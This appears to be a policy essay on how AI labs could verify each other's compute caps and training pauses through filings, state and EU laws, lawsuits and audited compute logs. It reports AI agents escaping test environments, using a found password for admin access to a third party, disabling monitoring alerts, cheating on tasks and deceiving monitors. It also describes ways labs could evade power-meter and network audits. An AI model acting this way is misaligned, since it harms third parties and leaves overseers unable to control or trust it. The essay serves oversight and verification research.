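A lab trains models, runs research experiments and serves customers on the same kinds of chips, often at the same site. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D) in 2025. The final training runs of released models are a small part of R&D. Denain and Wu estimate that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation actually performed, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

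If final training runs took the same share of OpenAI's computing in 2025 as in 2024, they would have used about 5% of the total. Epoch's estimate of that total is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, so OpenAI could have doubled the computing it used for final runs without visibly changing the estimate.

A lab's computing capacity can grow while its final training runs shrink. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, and it released GPT-5 that August. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had put its effort into RL and other training after pretraining, which let a smaller model do better. By Epoch's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 might have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, while the newer methods could get the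 same performance from $20 million and $2 million. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, and a cap on the final run would not have covered this growth.

Epoch also asks whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a smaller model's total when the large model generates training data for the smaller one. The parties to a pact would have to settle that before they could agree on what a breach was.

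Epoch's lab-by-lab figures, published in September 2026, stop at the end of 2025 and cover each lab's total computing. They therefore provide no estimate of the computing used to train any closed 2026 model, such as GPT-6 Astra.

A pause in training would be even harder to detect, because the cooling equipment stays in place and the lab can give the free chips to customers or to experiments. Drone and thermal images can help show that a building is operating, but not what its chips are computing. A rival that could measure a site's electricity use would still have trouble interpreting a dip, since Epoch says data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. To find out which jobs had stopped, the rival would need the lab's own logs.

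### What job advertisements and staff moves show

Hiring gives a rival evidence about a lab's plans. Career pages are public, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles had grown in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research roles made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

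The job advertisements were most useful for spotting new projects. OpenAI wanted engineers to work on a camera for a battery-powered device and on running models on the device, and it had 21 open roles related to designing its own chips. Anthropic was hiring a team to build very realistic environments for training models on long tasks. A competitor worried about models that work unsupervised for long periods could infer from this that Anthropic was investing in them, but not how much training it had done.

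Job advertisements are much weaker evidence of safety effort. Denain and Hutcheson report no separate figure for safety roles. They also warn that a team with 20 vacancies may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. A fully staffed safety team would have no vacancies, and an observer might conclude that the lab had lost interest in safety.

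Job labels can also obscure what kind of safety work a lab is hiring for. The job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has shown 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind in a category that combines safety, policy and security, so a reader cannot tell from the totals which lab is hiring more people to study whether models pursue harmful aims. OpenAI has advertised for a *Data Scientist, Safety* to work on its safety teams, which deal with misaligned models but also with fraud, abuse and the protection of vulnerable users. It has also sought an agent safety researcher to work closely with its capabilities and training teams. The advertisement is consistent with work that prevents serious accidents and with work that mainly makes a commercial product more dependable.

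A rival can infer a little more from specific job titles. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was recruiting experts in particular catastrophic harms, at salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s. A spokesperson said that the titles named the exact harm to attract the right candidates, and that such experts stress-test models before release. A rival can tell from this that Anthropic is willing to pay for the expertise, but not whether a bad test result would delay a release.

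Hiring also changes too slowly to reveal a short pause. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for AI safety testing, training and related work, found that half of 500 advertisements had closed within 46 days and a quarter were still up after 110. His data cover one board and 94 companies, so they are only a rough guide to the frontier labs. Still, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would have ended before the typical advertisement closed, and a new employee then needs time to start work. If a pact counted safety vacancies as evidence of compliance, a lab could meet that requirement by advertising jobs it was in no hurry to fill.

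A lab can also learn from people it hires from a rival. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves between five labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, fewer than two a month. The list leaves out unreported moves and people who left for universities or other employers, so a cluster of departures from one lab's safety team might barely show up in it. A single recruit who had worked on the rival's training runs could tell a lab more than the whole list, if confidentiality agreements allowed it, but would know only what the rival was doing up to the day they left.

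## What can an outsider prove from filings and legally required reports?

A recruit from a rival lab may know a great deal, but a court would give little weight to what he tells his new employer. A document that the rival's executives signed is much stronger evidence, but still limited. Suppose a lab reports to a state government that it tested a model before its staff began using it. The report proves that the lab made the claim on that date, but not that anyone independent checked the claim or that an adjudicator could punish the lab if it were false. Securities filings, state laws, European rules and voluntary accords differ widely on those two points.

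### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company then sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. Competitors can read the filing. Anthropic's top executives and most of its directors had to sign it, and American courts generally accept a company's own statements as evidence against it, despite the rule against hearsay.

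The filing is most informative about computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029. Epoch AI had already listed Anthropic as a tenant in SpaceXAI's data centres, but a rival can now cite Anthropic's own filing for this and for the price, which is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity.

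The accounts also show how Anthropic divides its computing between research and customers, which satellite images cannot show. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

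These figures cannot show whether Anthropic kept to a cap on training compute. If an hour on one H100 cost $2, $9.7 billion would buy 4.85 billion chip-hours. At a quarter of the chip's peak speed, each hour yields about 9 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of about 4.4 × 10^27. That compute could have gone to about fourteen training runs at a cap of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, one run far above the cap, or only experiments. The contracts cannot show whether Anthropic paused training either. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of the money however little computing it uses, so its payments would continue even if it stopped training.

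Anthropic also disclosed facts about safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems outside their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to a third party's system. Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving an internet connection open against instructions. It also said it had delayed a training run to improve its security. In the November amendment, Rijo found a new warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold its safety policy sets for AI having dramatically accelerated progress. Outsiders would have found it very hard to establish any of this if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

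### Who checked the prospectus, and who could punish a lie in it?

Before a company sells its shares, SEC staff may ask it to support its claims or to explain its risks and contracts more fully. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October public filing. It filled in the table on 2 November. Staff questions may have prompted some of its revisions, but companies also revise filings for other reasons.

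The SEC does not endorse the filings it reviews. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The third-quarter accounts were also unaudited. Accountants audit a company's annual financial statements, but not its description of a security incident. The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, have some reason to check the unaudited parts, because investors can sue them too.

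The penalty for a false statement can be large. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact or is misleading because it omits one. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company, unlike its directors and underwriters, cannot defend itself by showing that it investigated carefully. Deliberately making a false statement is also a crime.

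Under Section 11, buyers can claim losses measured from the price they paid, up to the offer price. If Anthropic's shares stood at $60 when investors sued, buyers could recover $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for the whole offering, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. If the shares stayed above the $83 offer price, as they did when trading opened, buyers would have nothing to claim. A lie about safety that never hurt the share price could therefore go unpunished under Section 11. Buyers also have to sue within three years of the offering.

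A rival lab that relied on a false statement about safety would have no claim under Section 11 unless it had bought shares. Even then, it could recover only its loss on the shares, not what it lost by keeping its side of a pact. It might do better to take its evidence to the SEC.

Much of what Anthropic wrote about safety would also be hard to prove false. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models could resist being shut down and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. They have good reason to, since investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue. A warning shows that Anthropic thinks something could happen, but it is poor evidence that it has happened.

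Courts sometimes hold companies accountable for misleading warnings. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Google's parent, Alphabet, had described security problems as a possibility after it already knew of one. Anthropic's statement that it "may" soon reach its threshold could be challenged in the same way if its internal records showed that it had already decided it had passed the threshold.

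Opinions get more legal protection than statements of fact. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it, such as a warning from its own experts. Suing over emphasis would be even harder. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, for example, the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

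Filings also cover some labs better than others. A delayed training run matters to Anthropic's investors because Anthropic does little except build and sell AI models. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies with large advertising businesses, so a similar delay there might be too small to count as material. An agreement that relied on securities filings would reveal much more about Anthropic than about its partners.

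### Reports under California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law for frontier AI labs, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, post a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send both risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response.

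The assessments sent to the state cover internal deployment, the stage rivals find hardest to observe. A large developer must send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Rivals see none of these documents, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, along with reports from employees who raise concerns. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents that does not name the developers.

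SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how far it used outside evaluators, but not to use any. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer also violates the law if it breaks its framework. If two labs wrote the same promise into their frameworks, such as a list of tests to run before internal deployment, California's attorney general could therefore act against either one for breaking it. Either lab could drop the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

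The fine is small for companies of this size. BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, and the statute applies that limit to each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lab would probably worry more about the publicity and any lawsuits that a finding against it might encourage.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

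New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The reports go to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

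Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits add will depend on which records the auditors can see. They could compare a lab's written procedures with its published framework to show that the two match. To show that the lab followed those procedures, they would have to examine its test records and training logs. A rival would also need to see at least the auditor's conclusion. Until 2028, a pact that relied on state law would depend mostly on what labs report about themselves.

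The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute and training time, and supply it to the Commission on request. Outsiders could only estimate these figures from chips and buildings, with wide errors. The Commission must protect the developer's trade secrets, so rivals mostly learn only that a model is on its list.

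The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet the AI Act's duties. Signing is voluntary: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessment, by the time the model goes on the European market. The public may get only a summary of that report. The developer must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model. Signatories generally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can find no one qualified.

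The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It has started by requesting information. A developer that gives an incorrect or misleading answer faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $140 million. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so a fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion.

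The Act is weaker on internal deployment because its duties apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market. A model that the developer uses only for its own research can fall outside those duties. California's quarterly summaries give a regulator more information about internal deployment than the EU does, but they are backed by a much smaller fine.

| Document | Deadline | Who reads it | Main penalty |
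|---|---|---|---|
| Share prospectus (S-1) | Before the company sells shares | Everyone | Buyers' losses below the offer price |
| SB 53 framework and release report | Yearly review; by release | Everyone, apart from redactions | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 summary of internal-use risks | Every three months, or as the developer sets | California | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | California; the public gets anonymous totals | $1 million per violation |
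| RAISE incident report | 72 hours | New York | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU notice of training compute | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU model report | Normally by release in the EU | European Commission; the public may get a summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Most of these reports go only to a regulator, so a lab would have to trust the regulator to spot a breach by the other lab in the agreement. The labs could agree to send each other copies, but Belfield's worry about competition law would then apply.

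None of these rules requires a lab to announce that it has started or stopped a training run, which is the fact a pause depends on. The EU notice comes closest, but it reveals only that a run has passed 10^25 FLOP or is about to. A lab that broke a pause might still meet this requirement by sending the notice on time.

### From a voluntary promise to a court

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is not legally binding. If one company never appointed its auditor, the others could complain publicly, but the accord gives no one the power to fine it.

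A company can still be sued over a voluntary promise if it tells the public that it is keeping the promise and an attorney general disagrees. California's suit against OpenAI is an example. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

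Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He says the models instead ignore instructions, cheat on tasks, deceive the systems that monitor them and attack third parties. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta calling the attack one of 80 known incidents.

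If the case goes ahead, a judge could rule on a statement that readers could previously only believe or doubt. California courts generally ask whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public, so the state would not have to prove that OpenAI intended to. Its lawyers could demand internal messages and test records, and question staff under oath. This access matters because Bonta argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the violations. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more than a fine under SB 53.

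No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack, to stronger safeguards and to a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office.

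The court will probably find it easier to judge OpenAI's precise statements than its vague ones. Logs may show whether a test environment was connected to the internet, but OpenAI can defend a claim that it puts safety first by listing everything it has spent on safety. The same difficulty arises in a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, in which Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that the product was safe.

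California did not need SB 53 to bring its case, and SB 53 might not have covered the attack. Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The parties could argue at length about whether agents that broke out of a security test met that description.

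The suit may also make labs more reluctant to publish. If OpenAI had not published its October report on disabled monitoring, Bonta would have had less to quote. A lab that expects its admissions to be quoted in a complaint has a reason to make fewer of them, and rivals would then lose information. Confidential reporting to a regulator reduces this problem, because a lab can admit a failure without telling its competitors or customers. But the lab would still be giving evidence to a state that might sue it, since SB 53 allows California's emergency office to pass reports on to the attorney general.

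A court is also slow compared with a training run. Bonta filed his suit 17 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a ruling could take years, which would be too late to enforce a six-week pause.

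## What could audited compute logs prove?

A compute log records what each chip did and when. An audit of one could establish how much computation went into a model, which rivals can only estimate from chips and buildings. If California's case against OpenAI goes ahead, the state's lawyers may get to read the company's training records, but OpenAI wrote those records itself. They would be stronger evidence if an independent inspector had compared them with the chips, the electricity use and the finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

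### What the log would contain

Cloud companies already keep part of the log. They record which chips each customer used and for how long, because they bill for it, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their cloud providers hold the basic figures and could contradict a false log. But a provider's records cover only its own machines, and a bill for a million chip-hours does not show which model the chips were training.

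To connect chips to a model, the log needs an entry for every job that records the start and end times, the chips, the training data, the code and settings, and the saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) gives a similar list for a signed training record, in which a hash can stand in for a file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and it is practically impossible to find a different file with that hash or to reconstruct the file from it. A lab can therefore give an auditor the hash of a checkpoint today and show the checkpoint months later, and the auditor can confirm that it is the same file.

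The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but a lab can sign a false record. Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to protect companies that download models from strangers. Their short position paper reports no test results.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips produce evidence the lab could not edit. Each chip in a training run holds a slice of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In this design, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip at random moments, hashes the slice and stores the hash out of the lab's reach. The moments have to be random because a lab that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each pause. The lab keeps the slice and a transcript of every run, which records the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. When an inspector later finds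 a hash on a chip, the lab has to produce the transcript that leads to it.

This is still a proposal. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 count their own operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that metering a lab could not tamper with would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough chips.

### How many chips would an auditor have to inspect?

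The auditor would pick chips at random from the lab's list, check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector could find. A lab that did not want inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site with the storage removed.

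If a fraction q of the listed chips took part in a forbidden run and the auditor inspects n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1% of the chips are misused, 300 inspections have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. The chance is nearly the same for a million chips as for 100,000. The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the share of misused chips. For the same 95% chance, an auditor needs 29 inspections if the share is 10% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

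A lab cannot make the share very small if it wants to train a large model. At half of an H100's peak speed, 1,000 chips would need 19 years to perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To finish within a year, the lab would need about 19,000 chips. That is 19% of a stock of 100,000, and 15 inspections would probably find at least one of those chips.

The formula assumes that every misused chip holds evidence of the misuse. Shavit suggests that chips save one hash every ten days on average. A chip that trained for 30 days would then have a 95% chance of holding at least one, and the 300 inspections would succeed about 94% of the time. Shavit's own calculation accounts for the chance that a chip holds no hash. In it, an owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 60 inspections a year for a 90% chance of exposing a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and an owner of 10 million would face about 6,000.

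These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A hash a chip saved before the run passed the limit is consistent with a legal run, so a lab that stopped 5% over the limit would leave very few incriminating hashes. Shavit proposes halving the threshold in the calculation, which means more inspections. He would also have to exempt some chips, because the firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling.

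### Chips that are not on the list

Suppose the lab lists 100,000 chips and trains the forbidden model on 20,000 others that a subsidiary rents abroad. A sixth of the 120,000 chips are misused, but the auditor samples only from the list, which includes none of them. The auditor could inspect all 100,000 listed chips without learning anything about the breach.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the job of checking what a developer declares from the job of making sure that it declares everything. The second job requires accounting for all the work in known data centres and showing that no data centres are hidden. Shavit would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make efficient training chips. A group of governments could count the chips as they left and keep a directory of owners,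 updated at each resale. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. The directory would start with a large gap, because hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote. Epoch AI still cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's total.

Companies keep accounts, which gives their auditors an advantage over inspectors of foreign states. At $2 an hour, 20,000 chips cost about $350 million a year, and someone has to pay for them. But that is less than 2% of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on research computing, so it would not stand out in the total. The auditor would have to read the individual contracts, including those of subsidiaries and partners.

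Evidence of a violation may also come from people. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined violator could get round the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

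### Does the electricity match the log?

A lab could also run forbidden work on listed chips and leave it out of the log. Every operation uses energy, so a meter that the auditor controls might reveal the extra work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could miss. The energy it records is

total energy = declared work + hidden work + overhead,

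and the auditor does not know how much each operation cost. On Nvidia's A100, a chip older than the H100, an operation in 16-bit arithmetic took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A cheating lab can do its declared work at the cheap end of that range, while the auditor has to allow for the expensive end.

The gap could hide a lot of computation. Suppose declared work fills 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion operations a second. That is 131 trillion operations a second, and an uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules on each adds up to 143 joules every second. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 41. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 joules would be enough for about 361 trillion of them. The chip works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so it has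 just enough spare time to do them all. The hidden work would be 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity, which is the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues report.

The worst case assumes the lab has every advantage at once. A schedule that an adversary could use in practice hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the auditor can re-run the declared work under the same chip settings, and the tightest of the other restrictions also apply, the most a lab could hide falls to 0.059 of capacity. On 100,000 chips, that would still equal the full output of 5,900. If the same fraction held for H100s, a lab with 100,000 of them could hide 10^26 operations in about 196 days. The measurements come from single A100s, and the calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which a meter cannot confirm.

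A faster recording of the current can show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from ordinary use and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights. When they disguised training by mixing small updates into ordinary use, the software detected it in only 48% to 88% of cases, until they added a rule that looked for the drop in power. These disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

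*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests software that detects undeclared work without needing examples of cheating. The software compares a chip's activity with a reference recording of the declared work and raises an alarm when they differ. On a test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on a clean reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the software missed a run that shared the chip with declared work, and it raised no extra alarms. An auditor would therefore have to watch the lab make the recording and later test the alarm with known training. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and the lab may have an innocent explanation.

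Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip. The test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers a whole facility but uses simulated power traces. These results don't establish whether sensors could recognise RL, because much of an RL run resembles ordinary use.

### Does the network traffic match?

Hidden work is much less useful to a lab if the results cannot leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed. The auditor would receive only the hashes. Later it would choose some at random, and the lab would have to supply the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the declared jobs produced it. If the lab had misreported 0.1% of the records,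 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

A lab could try to smuggle information out by varying the timing of messages or by using spare fields in their headers, so the device would even out the timing and rewrite the fields. It would not catch information that a lab hid in the content of a customer's request, or stop the lab from training a forbidden model and keeping it in the building. The scheme depends on physical monitoring to ensure there is no other cable or transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

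### Re-running parts of the training

Power and traffic records can show that a log is plausible. The auditor can repeat part of a training run to confirm that it produced a particular model. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original and still not confirm this, because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honestly conducted runs that start from different random numbers produce different, equally valid models. But if the log specifies the starting point and the order of the data, anyone with the right hardware can repeat a short stretch almost exactly. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one on the logged data and compares the result with the later one.

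Proof-of-training-data comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for showing who had trained a model, which other researchers soon found ways to fool. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the newer method, in which the developer has to convince an auditor that certain data produced a model. The developer commits to its random numbers in advance. A model also does unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just seen, so the auditor is suspicious of a checkpoint that does no better than usual on the data in the log. These checks caught every attack known from work on proof-of-learning, but an attack in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) got past this method and two others in at least one setting each.

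Rounding causes much of the remaining difficulty. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so rounding errors can make an honest repeat drift from the original. One remedy is to force the arithmetic to be identical. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a complete pretraining run of a small open model that anyone can check step by step on an ordinary computer, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, but the main matrix calculations ran several times slower. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a slowdown of only 9% to 13% when fine-tuning existing models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all 2,100 steps it repeated matched exactly.

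Su and colleagues instead accept small differences between updates. They repeated honest training on different hardware, measured how far the updates drifted apart, and rejected anything outside that range. The method added 14.3% to the computation, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded. An auditor could also repeat less of the training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses quick fingerprints of a model's behavior and repeats steps only occasionally, in runs with models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

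How many segments the auditor repeats matters as much here as with chips. *ReplayAudit* describes a trial in which an adversary faked one step in a run of 20 units. A public source of random numbers picked three units to check, including the fake one, and the audit rejected the run. If every unit was equally likely to be picked, the chance of checking the fake one was only 15%. A lab that faked a large part of a run would almost certainly fail such a test, but one that inserted a single bad update might pass.

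These models are far smaller than anything that trains on tens of thousands of chips. An auditor with 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would need 69 days to repeat 1% of a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating 0.1% would take a week, if the auditor's machines could hold the model. RL adds another problem, because Shavit's method requires a lab to commit to its training data before a run starts. In RL the model generates much of that data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to it.

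### How would a lab keep its secrets?

A transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would like to know, so no lab will give one to a rival, and many would hesitate to give one to an auditor. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The lab first gives the auditor only hashes of its files, then loads the files themselves into the cluster. A program there checks that the files match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and tests the result against the rules. The auditor would learn only whether the lab passed. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an open problem.

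The lab also has to be sure that the auditor's equipment is not extracting confidential information. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, a passive splitter in the optical cable gives the lab a copy of everything sent to the auditor, so the lab can check that only hashes are leaving. Sensors carry a similar risk. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions, so a lab could reasonably insist that raw recordings stay on site.

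Cryptography might one day remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to training. A lab would publish hashes of its data and starting model, and a proof that training followed the stated rules. According to Su and colleagues, such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Their method requires less but offers no privacy during a dispute, because the provider has to make the data and checkpoints for the disputed segment available.

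In an agreement between labs, the auditor could tell the other labs only whether a lab had complied. This would reduce concerns about competition law, but the auditor's staff would still have seen more than the rival labs, which might later try to hire them.

### Which claims could a log settle?

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The run used less than 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours and a transcript, with random segments repeated |
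| Training stopped on 1 October and resumed on 12 November | Hashes that the auditor received at the time, and an account of what the chips did in between |
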